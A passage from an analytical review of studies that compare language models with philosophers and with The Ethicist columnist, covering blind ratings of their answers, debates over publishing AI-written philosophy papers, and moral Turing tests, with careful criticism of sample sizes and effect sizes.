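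The model's imitations scored higher on coherence than the real physicists, by 7.7 points, and the real philosophers, by 5.0. The measure rewards ratings that vary little once ratings of the instrumentalist statements are reversed, so a respondent who answered 50 to everything would apparently get the top score. Some of the model's coherence may just be a tendency to avoid extreme ratings.

No human judge took part, and Pizzochero and Dellaferrera say that this wasn't a genuine Turing test. The model returned 30 numbers per persona and never had to give a reason. Those numbers may be useful to someone planning a survey, but they are very weak evidence that a machine can philosophise.

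### Philosophers rate answers without knowing the author

Philosophers were at first unimpressed by language models' capacity for original work. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers at American universities. Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 on a topic of their choice during the interview. Some thought models could help with undergraduate teaching or with getting to know a topic, but none was convinced that they could reliably help with serious critical thinking. The philosophers called the models "bland" and "cowardly", and complained that they took no position and showed no curiosity.

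These opinions were about the models of the time and came from people who knew what they were using. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, combined interviews with blind ratings and repeated both every year from 2023 to 2025. The raters, who were Chinese-speaking philosophy students and scholars, proposed questions that they thought would best separate human answers from machine ones. They also drew up the rubric, which scored accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality from 1 to 5. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one randomly chosen question, and a language model answered every question. The raters then scored the answers without knowing who had written each one.

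| Year | Model | Model's average score | Human average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model led on all six criteria. Its lead was widest on coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and narrowest on originality (3.8 to 3.6).

The reversal is striking, but the study is too small and too loosely reported to provide much evidence for it. It began with 16 raters, of whom only four had doctorates and three were undergraduates. By 2025 there were 12 raters according to the text but 14 according to the participant table. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and say their analysis is still under way. The paper also includes a chart of how long people took to complete tasks with and without AI, but the methods section describes no such tasks.

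With only eleven human answers a year, a single one can move the average a lot. If one philosopher had scored 4 instead of 2 for originality, the human average would have risen by about 0.18, nearly the whole of the model's lead on that criterion. The averages also cover different questions, because the model answered all of them and each philosopher answered just one. Human scores rose by almost half a point over the three years, though the same eleven people were writing. Perhaps they tried harder, the questions got easier, or the raters became more generous. If the questions or the raters changed, part of the model's improvement may have the same cause. But a general rise in scores can't explain why the gap went from 0.60 in the humans' favour to 0.44 in the model's.

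Although the ratings improved, the raters' opinions hardened, and by 2025 most of them held that a model can be a useful tool but can't really think philosophically. Meng and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that the rubric misses what philosophers value most, such as the courage to question a premise. At least some of it has a simpler explanation. One rater described attacking a model's argument about free will by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. The model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. A rater could easily notice this failure to defend an argument over several turns and still give high marks to a single well-organised answer, and both judgments may be right.

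### Should journals publish machine-written papers?

If models keep improving at philosophy, journals will have to decide whether to publish their work. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should strongly consider publishing an AI-written philosophy paper if it is excellent, by which they mean original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. They don't claim that AI can write such a paper yet. They cite the Dennett quiz as a sign that AI can already emulate analytic philosophers passably. Single paragraphs are limited evidence for that, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

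Whether journals should publish philosophy written by models depends on what journals are for. Eva and colleagues say that their main purpose is to spread excellent philosophy. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a letter explaining what happened, and the referees accept the paper before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues think most people would say that the journal should still publish it. If so, how a paper was produced doesn't matter much to whether it should be published. Hiring committees might then overrate Bob, but it is up to them to deal with that.

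Eva and colleagues propose a "Sponsorship Model" to keep journals from drowning in submissions. At least one human would have to check a machine-written paper, including its citations, and vouch for it. Journals would also limit sponsorship, for example by allowing each philosopher to sponsor only one such paper a year, or by barring sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year. If the paper were plagiarised or terrible, the sponsor and the editors could be held responsible. Eva and colleagues also argue that author accountability can't be essential, because journals already publish work by people who are anonymous or dead.

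The most serious objection Eva and colleagues consider is that machines would crowd humans out of the journals and so discourage people from doing philosophy. They reply that most philosophers already lose out to a few brilliant ones and carry on anyway, and that people could still teach, discuss and write for pleasure. They add that chess became more popular after computers surpassed the best players. But chess tournaments ban computers, so players don't have to compete against them. If anything, the comparison supports keeping some journals for humans. Eva and colleagues would allow this but don't want it to be the rule.

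Bob's case also leaves out the difficulty that editors face. We are told that his paper is excellent, but an editor has to find out whether a submission is any good. In July 2026, Schwitzgebel argued that journals should reject AI-written papers because of this difficulty, as quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he thinks that readers, who have limited time and expertise, need evidence about which arguments are worth their attention. In his view, the fact that an expert human wrote a text is such evidence, even if a model could have produced the same words.

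Schwitzgebel claims that "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs." Experts choose words in response to distinctions they may not be aware of noticing. Having an expert read and approve a model's draft isn't enough, because the expert can easily accept a phrase they would never have chosen. He objects only to having AI do the composition, not to every use of AI in writing.

The claim that human experts think better is open to challenge, as one commenter said. It could also become false, in which case the same reasoning would favour the machine's papers. Schwitzgebel's argument is about the present balance of evidence, so it is compatible with what Eva and colleagues say about a future in which AI writes excellent papers. They still differ over authorship, because Eva and colleagues want journals to assess a paper mainly on its excellence, whereas Schwitzgebel treats human authorship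 as part of the evidence for that excellence.

The philosopher Dale Miller objected that human authorship matters less once a paper is published. It helps him decide whether to read a stranger's draft online, but acceptance by a leading journal such as *Ethics* is already strong evidence of quality, and the author's identity adds much less. This seems right for readers of journals, but it doesn't help editors and referees, who have to read the paper before it is accepted. Another commenter replied that even top journals vary a lot in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have.

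Eli Alshanetsky accepts Schwitzgebel's point about the value of expert word choice but rejects the rule for journals, because nobody has a reliable public way to check who wrote a text. Editors would have to rely on honour pledges and their own sense of what human prose sounds like. That would favour people they already trust, and authors writing in a second language could easily fall under suspicion. One such author pointed out that correcting grammar with AI can make a paper look machine-written even though its ideas didn't come from a machine. These seem to be the strongest objections to a ban, since they apply even if Schwitzgebel is right about the evidence.

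Matthew Braham asked why anyone who would read an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would refuse to read its convincing answer to the problem of consciousness. Patrick Lin answered that mathematicians can check a proof, while philosophers usually have no agreed way to check an answer. He also argued that a person with a chatbot can produce arguments faster than anyone can respond to them, so ignoring AI-written work is a reasonable way to save time. Braham replied that philosophers can check some claims, such as the claim that two of Kant's principles are equivalent. He has a point, but much of moral philosophy can't be checked that way.

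Even in mathematics, a correct paper may not be worth reading. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, described talking to someone at OpenAI who had generated about a thousand mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, and someone still had to find them. This account is second-hand.

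### What is the philosophy for?

Some of the disagreement is about what philosophy is supposed to produce. A commenter named Nick argued that mechanising human work gives power to the machines' owners and takes creative careers away from the young, and he asked why a better defence of some philosophical thesis would be worth that. Daniel Greco, who also edits and referees, answered by comparing a machine-written paper to a cure for cancer. A doctor might be sad to lose a meaningful career, but it would be perverse to hope that nobody finds the cure. Greco thinks the same applies to philosophical papers if they benefit anyone besides their authors. Daniel Groll replied that a patient can benefit from a cure without understanding it, whereas a philosophical paper is no use to anyone who can't appreciate it, and people might lose that ability if they stopped doing philosophy themselves. Alshanetsky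 added that judging an answer requires real alternatives to it, and that nobody can check the answer if all the alternatives come from AI.

Greco largely agreed and compared the future he imagines to his own relationship with mathematics. He knew early on that he would never prove important theorems, but he still works through proofs because he wants to understand them.

In August 2026, Dan Kaufman rejected the comparison with cures. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, he argues that philosophers have disagreed about the main questions for thousands of years and will never settle on a set of truths. He says philosophy is more like literature because it expresses a particular person's outlook and voice, so it matters where the ideas come from. One reader objected that philosophy's record looks worse than it is because questions leave the field once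 people answer them, as happened with the question of whether matter is made of atoms. Another, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophy accumulates a different kind of result, such as knowledge of which objections a theory can't meet. Much of that work is trying one objection after another, and he expects AI to become very good at it.

If Kaufman is right, no blind rating could show that a machine's paper is as good as a person's, because the raters wouldn't know the most important thing about each paper. On Jimenez-Cordero's view, one could test a model fairly directly by checking whether the objections it finds work.

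### What editors have seen, and a competition

So far, editors report seeing few good papers that they suspect AI wrote. Several discussed such submissions in the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* Easwaran had received about a dozen papers that he suspected AI had largely written, and only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He spotted another only after the referee had reported on it. In these papers, formal machinery went unused and promised arguments never appeared. About half, he said, argued that AI can't be a knower. Greco hadn't seen a good one either. The papers he suspected went on for pages with little substance, so he could recommend rejecting them without mentioning AI.

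Easwaran believes a worthwhile paper in largely AI-composed prose is possible, and Greco is uncomfortable with rejecting a publishable paper because a machine wrote it. Their openness makes their reports more credible, but they can only describe the papers they suspected. They probably wouldn't have noticed a good machine-written paper that someone had edited carefully. Referees and editors also disagree about particular cases. The post quotes a referee who felt certain that AI had written most or all of a submission, but whose editor didn't share that confidence.

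The first AI Philosophy Competition, now under way, avoids this problem because AI must generate most of each essay and entrants must say so. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising it, with funding from Forethought Research. Entrants may submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. The rules allow some human guidance, and entrants must also submit a report on how they produced each essay. The organisers have named twelve judges so far, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Easwaran and Greco. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods.

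The winning essays should be a better guide to what models can do at their best than the papers that reach editors, because entrants have a strong incentive to submit good work. They won't show what models usually do, since an entrant can generate hundreds of essays and submit three, and the philosophical judgement needed to choose the best three may well be the entrant's. The methodology reports should help readers judge the entrant's contribution if they record how many drafts the entrant discarded and who noticed the mistakes. The rules don't provide for comparison with human-written essays, so a prize won't show that an essay is better than a good graduate student's. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

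## Model advice rated against a newspaper ethicist

An advice column makes it easy to compare a model's writing with a person's because the newspaper has already printed a human answer to each question. In The Ethicist, that answer hasn't always come from a philosopher. Randy Cohen, a humorist, wrote the column from 1999 to 2011. In 2015 the New York Times Magazine turned it into a podcast with three hosts and printed edited transcripts. One reader asked for "a real ethicist like Randy Cohen" instead, according to The Wesleyan Argus' *“The Ethicists,” Featuring Amy Bloom, to Resolve Final Quandry* (2015). Bloom, a novelist and one of the hosts, pointed out that Cohen had written for the talk-show host David Letterman. Kwame Anthony Appiah joined the podcast in May and took over the column alone when the podcast ended that September. Bloom called him "the real deal" because he was a professor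 of moral philosophy.

Current Affairs' *The Bourgeois Morality of ‘The Ethicist’* (2024) quotes Appiah as saying that an ethical question is, roughly, one about how you ought to behave and what you owe to other people. He also wants to show readers how to think about questions in their own lives, so he writes for a large audience as well as for the letter writer.

The column suits an experiment. The letters describe problems that people say they really have, and the replies are short enough to rate in a few minutes. New letters appear every week, so researchers can choose ones that can't have been in a model's training data. It is less clear that the column can serve as a standard of good moral advice, though people often treat it as one when they interpret the results.

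### GPT-4 against Appiah

Terwiesch and Meincke's *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023) used the 20 dilemmas that The Ethicist published from May to August 2023. Both work at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and they say neither is an expert in ethical decision-making. The version of GPT-4 they used was trained on information up to September 2021, so it couldn't have seen the letters or Appiah's replies.

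The researchers' prompt told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist answering readers' questions and included a sample reply by Appiah to a different letter. They revised the prompt many times until the model's replies resembled his in length and layout, with his averaging 343 words and the model's 323. They say they didn't analyse the quality of the answers while doing this. They then generated one reply to each letter and used it, so the results don't depend on picking the model's best attempt.

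One letter came from a 44-year-old man with a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. His spouse, a doctor who works long hours, doesn't know about the fund. He asked whether to reveal it, since the secret was getting hard to bear. GPT-4 advised him to tell the truth. It wrote that trust is the foundation of a relationship and that his spouse might have chosen to work less with a safety net, and it praised his move towards honesty.

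This advice is sensible, and readers would understandably find it useful. But the man also wrote that he had told his spouse he was a consultant, and the reply never mentions this. He has to confess to a lie about his job as well as a secret about money, and the lie is surely harder to confess. The reply also leaves out that he had repeatedly told his spouse they didn't need to work. The spouse knew there was a safety net but was wrong about where it came from, which weakens the reply's best argument. A philosopher marking the reply would probably take points off for both omissions, but a reader asked only how useful it is might not notice them.

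Terwiesch and Meincke recruited three groups of judges: 100 people from the paid survey website Prolific, 90 Wharton MBA students from a class Terwiesch taught, and a panel of 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), who were each paid $250. Some of the judges saw one reply at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7, imagining that they had sent the letter themselves. The others saw both replies and chose the more useful one. Terwiesch and Meincke did not tell the judges who had written each reply.

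| Group | People who rated / chose | Appiah's average rating | GPT-4's average rating | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 50 / 50 | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 39 / 51 | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 6 / 12 | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The ratings are almost identical in every group. In the forced choice, only the Prolific participants had a statistically significant preference, and it was for the model. When Meincke and colleagues published these results again in 2026, they pooled the groups and reported that participants chose the model's advice 57% of the time. Most of that lead comes from Prolific. Among the MBA students and experts together, the model won 196 of 373 choices, or 53%. (The 2026 paper also counts 69 MBA students rather than 90, and 17 experts who responded, 11 of them in the forced choice.)

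### What the expert panel can tell us

The experts are the most interesting judges because they might notice flaws that other readers miss. Meincke and colleagues present their use of experts as an advance on earlier studies, which relied on lay people. They conclude that experts found the model's advice as valuable as Appiah's, but the panel was too small to support this conclusion.

Six experts gave 60 ratings in total. If about half were for each author, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±0.7 points on a seven-point scale, which is a medium effect (a Cohen's d of about 0.5). So the experts' averages of 4.94 and 4.92 are compatible with a medium-sized real difference in either direction, which a larger panel would easily have found.

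The forced choice is even less conclusive. Meincke and colleagues give an uncertainty range for the odds that an expert would pick the model, which converts to a probability of about 34% to 75% for a typical expert and letter. Experts could therefore prefer Appiah by about two to one, or the model by as much as three to one. For the whole sample, the ratings rule out a lead for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point, but most of those ratings came from Prolific participants.

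It also matters who the experts were. Terwiesch and Meincke say they recruited the panel mainly through their personal networks. They describe the academics on it as experts in "ethics and decision-making", a field that includes researchers who study managers' decisions as well as moral philosophers. They call the selection arbitrary but doubt that another panel would have produced a fundamentally different result. With so few judges, they can only guess at this, though the guess may be reasonable.

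They also consider the criticism that judges choosing at random would have produced a tie as well. They reply that the Prolific group spent 20 to 29 minutes on the task and did show a significant preference, and that highly paid academics and clergy are unlikely to have answered at random. The later experiment is better evidence against random judging, because its readers tended to agree on which letters each author had handled better.

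### Before and after reading the advice

For that experiment, Meincke and Terwiesch worked with Gideon Nave, a marketing professor at Wharton. They wanted to measure algorithm aversion, which is people's tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. The journal had accepted their plan in September 2024, before they collected the data, which makes it harder to adjust an analysis to get an attractive result. They showed five of the same 20 letters to each of 642 people recruited on Prolific.

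| What participants saw | People | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The letter only | 219 | 27.4% |
| The letter and both replies, with sources named | 211 | 46.8% |
| The letter and both replies, without sources | 212 | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become much less averse to a model's moral advice once they see how good it is. The rise from 27% to 47% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers changed the question. They asked the first group whether they would rather *receive* advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, and asked the others which of two replies was more *useful*. Someone can find a model's reply more useful and still prefer to get advice from a human expert. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that part of the change may come from the new wording.

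The comparison between the second and third groups doesn't have this problem, since both answered the same question about the same replies. Naming the sources lowered the model's share of choices by about seven percentage points. This was a fairly small drop, and people who knew which reply came from the model still chose it nearly half the time.

The blind result is also less favourable to the model than the one from 2023. With the same letters and recruitment website, the model's share fell from 60% to 54%. The first figure may have been high by chance because the sample was small. Or readers may have changed, since far more people were used to chatbot prose by the second experiment in 2025. The data can't separate these explanations, but the newer figure deserves more weight because it comes from about four times as many people.

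GPT-4's share of blind choices averaged 54% but varied a lot between letters. Based on the spread that Meincke and colleagues report, the model would win an estimated 69% of choices on a letter that suited it fairly well (one standard deviation above the average) and 39% on one that suited it fairly badly (one standard deviation below). Readers clearly preferred Appiah's advice on some letters and GPT-4's on others.

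In four of the 20 letters, people chose the AI less often after reading the replies than other participants had before reading anything. One was about whether you may move belongings that people leave on the beach to reserve a spot, and another was about whether to pay admission to a Confederate historical site. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these letters were less emotional than most, and that Appiah gave clear directions while GPT-4 was more abstract. This suggests that readers value a definite answer when the problem calls for one, but the researchers made the observation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

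Because people trust the advice less when they know a machine wrote it, Meincke and colleagues end the paper by suggesting that organisations could let users engage with the arguments before learning their source. They add that this would raise difficult questions about disclosure and manipulation. The recommendation is a little uncomfortable, because someone who asks for advice on a moral problem might reasonably think they need to know who or what is giving it.

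### What "rated higher" means

After choosing, participants in the larger experiment rated each reply from 1 to 7. When they could see the sources, they rated Appiah's replies 0.28 points higher than the model's (d = 0.18). When they couldn't, they rated the model's replies 0.11 points higher (d = 0.07), but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

A d of 0.2, as mentioned earlier, means that a random rating of one author's advice beats a random rating of the other's about 56 times in 100. To work this out for any d, suppose both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, σ. The averages then differ by d × σ. Draw one rating from each set and subtract. The result follows a bell curve too, centred on d × σ, and because the variation in the two ratings adds up, its standard deviation is σ√2. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

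Φ(dσ / σ√2) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If d is 0, this gives 50%. For Appiah's lead of 0.18 it gives

Φ(0.18 / 1.414) = Φ(0.127) ≈ 0.55

When readers knew who had written each piece of advice, a randomly chosen rating of Appiah's advice would be higher than one of the model's about 55 times in 100. When the sources were hidden, the model's rating would be higher about 52 times in 100.

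These figures are approximate, because real ratings are whole numbers and often tie, but they agree well with what people chose. Participants picked Appiah 53% of the time when the sources were named, and the model 54% of the time when the sources were hidden.

A headline such as "AI beats the ethicist" can describe a very small difference. The 2023 ratings gave a d of 0.08. By the formula, this means that if one reply were picked at random from each source, the model's would be rated higher only slightly more than half the time. The margin of error runs from 45 to 58 times in 100.

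### GPT-4o before 900 readers

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) compared a newer model with Appiah, using more letters and more judges. Psychologists Danica Dillion and Kurt Gray wrote it with Debanjan Mondal and Niket Tandon, who were then at the Allen Institute for AI.

Their first study compared GPT-3.5-turbo with ordinary people rather than with The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgments, some written by the model and some by other people. The raters found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them slightly more often. The human explanations came from survey participants who made up what Meincke and colleagues call a representative sample. Most people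 rarely write out moral justifications, and survey participants have little reason to polish them, so the model's small lead doesn't show whether it has moral expertise.

In the second study, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from Appiah on 50 dilemmas from the column. Dillion and colleagues report in the journal's abstract that Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

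The word "slightly" matters because even a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a sample this large. Suppose each of the 900 participants had rated only one reply, with half rating the model's and half rating Appiah's. A d of about 0.13 would have been significant, and by the formula above, the higher-rated source would then win about 54 comparisons in 100. If participants rated several replies each, an even smaller difference could have been significant.

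Nuance was an exception, as the model had no significant lead on it, The Decoder reports. Of the qualities that people rated, nuance is perhaps the closest to what a philosopher would look for in an answer, since it requires noticing what makes a case different from similar ones. But the ratings measured only readers' impressions of nuance. Later accounts have sometimes left out the lack of a significant lead. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* says that people rated models' answers as "even nuanced" by comparison with Appiah's.

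Participants in both studies often recognised the model's text, although nobody had told them beforehand that a model had written any of it. Dillion and colleagues therefore say that the models passed a "comparative" Moral Turing Test, in which judges compare the quality of the answers. The models would have failed the ordinary test, in which a machine has to pass as human.

The Wharton studies did not formally test whether people could identify the source of the advice, so there is no similar finding from them. Terwiesch and Meincke rely on emails from participants. Most eventually suspected that a machine had written some of the advice, and nearly all of the experts said it was hard to guess which. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes the 2023 experiment as an attempt to see whether people could tell Appiah's advice from ChatGPT's, but the researchers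 had asked the judges how useful the advice was, not who wrote it.

Dillion and colleagues changed their title between the preprint and the journal. They called the preprint *Large Language Models as Moral Experts? GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance*, and in it they claimed that models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", as quoted in Scientific American's article on the two projects. In the published title, the model "rivals" the ethicist in "perceived moral expertise". "Outperforms" could be defended as a description of the ratings, but adding "perceived" is the more important change, because ratings by the public measure how expert the advice seems. Many people first heard of the study through press reports on the preprint, which repeated the stronger claim.

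### Letters the model may have read

Meincke and colleagues raise the concern that GPT-4o, the model in Dillion's study, may have seen some of the letters and Appiah's replies during training. It could then have restated his best points in its own words, and a good score would show much less about its own ability to give advice. GPT-4o's training data extend into the period when at least some of the columns were published. Meincke and colleagues don't show that the model had memorised any of them or estimate how much difference that would make.

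Their choice of letters avoids the simplest form of the problem. They acknowledge that GPT-4 probably learned from Appiah's earlier columns, as Terwiesch also told Scientific American, and that this could help explain why the scores and the writing were so similar. Whether this counts against the model depends on what one wants to know. A philosophy student who reads every back issue and then gives good advice on a new letter has learned something. But many readers have similar problems. The 2023 letters include a man hiding an old relationship from his wife, a woman whose husband won't discuss retirement and an adult child who has cut off an unpleasant father. Appiah and other columnists have presumably answered many letters like these, so a model could do well by adapting their answers. Two letters about Taylor Swift tickets may have had newer details, but they raise old questions about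 fair prices and fair shares.

Researchers would have to write new moral problems to find out how well a model handles unfamiliar ones. *Discerning What Matters* did this, and also collected answers from several professional philosophers so that the comparison wouldn't depend on one person.

### Is Appiah the right opponent?

The worry about using Appiah as the only columnist is that people can reject his advice for good reasons. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, criticises many of his verdicts. He told one reader that it would be a good idea to report a couple who the reader believed had married only to get one of them citizenship, and another that a friend shouldn't shoplift even from companies that abuse their workers. The magazine objects that he worries about small offences by individuals and takes much larger injustices for granted. But replacing him with other columnists might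 not change the ratings much. Meincke and colleagues cite an earlier study by Howe and colleagues, which found that people preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of several professional columnists, including The Ethicist.

Equal ratings don't show whether a model's advice is good, whatever one thinks of Current Affairs's politics. Suppose a model gives roughly the same advice about the sham marriage as Appiah, and readers rate the two replies equally. The model's advice is good if Appiah is right, but if Current Affairs is right, both replies are bad and the model has only matched a respected columnist's mistakes.

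Current Affairs also complains that the column deals mostly with the private troubles of comfortable people. The magazine's selection of letters is hostile and meant to be funny, but the Wharton letters partly support the complaint. They include letters about a secret trust fund, a friend who mistreats her nannies, and feeling overpaid at a nonprofit. Others are heavier, such as one about child abuse in the writer's family and one about having children in a warming world. None is about how a hospital should ration treatment or what a judge should do with an unjust law. Meincke and colleagues still say their findings have implications for settings such as healthcare triage and legal decision support. They also concede that results from The Ethicist may not apply to every kind of moral decision, which seems the safer view.

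The format also limits Appiah, but he can consult other people. In the sample reply that Terwiesch and Meincke gave to GPT-4, he discusses a couple who plan to leave money only to children who marry suitable Jewish partners. After consulting a scholar of Judaism, he reports that the plan conflicts with much of the rabbinical tradition it is supposed to honour. This may be the most useful point in the reply. GPT-4 received the letter and the prompt, and could not consult anyone.

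An adviser who knew the letter writer could also have asked why the man with the trust fund said he was a consultant, or whether his spouse already suspected. Appiah and the model each had to answer once, without asking questions, so the comparison leaves out most of what a good adviser does in person. Terwiesch and Meincke accept this, and say they are evaluating Appiah's writing for the newspaper, not his ability to advise people. Their claim that AI would do an "equally good job" is about that writing, so it doesn't support Terwiesch's later comment to Knowledge at Wharton that everyone now has access to the highest-quality ethical advice whenever they want it.

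### Can readers judge the advice?

Gary Marcus cautioned, as mentioned earlier, that people who read quickly may misjudge advice that Appiah thought about at length. The times recorded in the 2023 study strengthen his point. The typical Prolific participant in the forced-choice group spent 29 minutes on about ten letters, or a little under three minutes on each. An ordinary reader needs nearly three minutes to read two replies, which total about 670 words, and more to read the letter itself. So the typical participant had time to read everything once, rather fast, and hardly any time to think about it. The experts took just under four minutes per letter. Terwiesch and Meincke discarded answers that took less than 20 seconds, but reading two such replies takes far longer than that.

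Terwiesch and Meincke have an answer to Marcus, although they didn't address it to him. They argue that most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution, so advice should be judged by how useful it seems to the person who has the problem. They would have liked to ask the letter writers, but the letters are anonymous, so they asked strangers to imagine being in the writer's place instead.

This is a fair defence of asking people what they find useful. Advice that nobody can use has failed, however well argued it is. But some answers can still be better than others when there is no single best one. If advice to the man with the trust fund overlooks his lie about his job, it is worse for that, even if he finds it comforting, and he might not notice the problem until the conversation with his spouse goes badly. People may also rate advice as useful but not follow it, or follow it and regret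 it. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they measured immediate preferences, not behaviour over time.

They are less careful about this elsewhere in the paper. They repeatedly refer to the "high quality" of the model's advice as something their pilot had established, and they say their results affirm that AI can deliver ethical advice of expert quality. But they had established only that readers, most of them lay people, found the advice useful. They acknowledge in their list of limitations that participants were judging the substance of the advice and its writing at the same time, which is a reason to distinguish perceived usefulness from quality.

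Averaging the ratings causes another problem. Terwiesch and Meincke point out that advice may have to be eccentric or controversial to change someone's mind, and that such advice gets a low average rating because many readers dislike it. They suggest that two replies, one rated 1 and the other 7, might serve a person better than a single reply rated 5 that confirms what most people already think. If so, the average rating favours the adviser who is less likely to offend. This could put Appiah, who sometimes tells readers that they are in the wrong, at a disadvantage against a model trained to please.

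The Decoder notes that Dillion's raters all came from the United States. Dillion and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' moral views matched those of non-Western populations less well. Raters elsewhere might score the model lower, but they might also score Appiah lower, since he writes for a New York newspaper.

Appiah and Terwiesch discussed the Wharton result by email, but only Terwiesch's account is public. According to Terwiesch, Appiah attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Terwiesch agrees, and has stopped reading the column because he feels he might as well ask ChatGPT. But if Appiah is right, one would expect these ratings even if the model had no special insight into the letters, because most people will find an answer sensible if it is close to what most people in their culture already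 believe.

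## Why readers prefer the model's answer

If Appiah is right about the "cultural average", readers like a model's advice because it agrees with them. They might also like it because it is smoothly written, kind to the person asking, or better reasoned. A rating combines these effects. To separate them, researchers have to change one and keep the rest fixed, which only some of the experiments so far have done.

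### Failing a test by doing too well

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). They saw that a machine could fail to pass as human because its answers were noticeably better than the person's, so they suggested a comparative version, which a machine passes if the judge finds its answers at least as moral as the human's.

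The comparative version fixes that problem, but its result depends heavily on the human opponent, because a machine can pass by beating someone who reasons badly. It also requires a judge who can recognise better moral answers.

Aharoni and colleagues believed they were the first to run both versions systematically. Of the 299 American adults who completed their survey, 286 passed the attention checks. Participants first compared GPT-4's passages with undergraduates' without knowing that a machine was involved, then tried to identify the machine's.

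In the first part, participants read ten pairs of passages and chose the better one on each of ten qualities, or said they had no preference. GPT-4's lead on a quality was the number of pairs in which a participant chose its passage minus the number in which they chose the student's. The median lead was three for intelligence, two for rationality and for agreement with the passage, one for trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being a better person, and zero for compassion. Participants seem to have been more impressed by the intelligence of GPT-4's passages than by their moral qualities.

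Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large (r = 0.64), although the median lead across all ten qualities was only 1.4 pairs out of ten. The two figures are compatible because r is the test's z-score divided by the square root of the number of participants (10.88 / √286). It is high when most people lean the same way, even if only slightly.

In the second part, participants identified the machine's passage about 71% of the time on average across the ten pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a passage about arson to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop.

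So GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original one, as Allen and colleagues had said a machine might. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that its better answers may have helped participants identify it, but one of their results counts slightly against this. Half of the pairs were about moral wrongs, such as hitting a boy who delivers pizza, and half were about breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Participants preferred the machine's answers more strongly on the moral wrongs, so if quality was the main clue, they should have identified the machine more often there. They did so slightly less often, about 70% of the time against 73% for breaches of convention. Ten pairs are too few to settle whether quality was the main clue, but other clues must have helped. When asked how the passages had differed, 70% of participants ticked word choice and 70% ticked length,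 though by then they knew that a machine had written half of the passages.

### Believing that a machine wrote it

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, examined how people's agreement with an answer relates to their guess about who wrote it. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models in the GPT-3.5 family. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification. Some scenarios had no moral content. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

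Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the decision and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess, and were right 64% of the time with the older model, text-davinci-002, and 71% with the newer one, text-davinci-003. The newer model's answers were probably easier to spot because they were more pedantic and repetitive. When asked whether an act was appropriate, the model tended to begin by repeating that the act was or wasn't appropriate.

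The paper appeared in August 2026, but both models date from 2022. *The Moral Turing Test*, a preprint from October 2024, already describes these two sets of answers. The preprint reports no significant difference in how often the thirty people approved of impersonal and personal sacrifices, while the published paper reports that they approved of impersonal ones significantly more often. With so few people, the result evidently depended on the details of the analysis.

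Participants agreed more with people's answers in the scenarios without moral content and more with the models' answers in the personal dilemmas. There was no significant difference in the impersonal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues also sorted the same answers by who participants thought had written them. In all three kinds of scenario, participants agreed more with the answers they attributed to people. In the personal dilemmas, they agreed more with the models' answers but tended to attribute the answers they agreed with to people.

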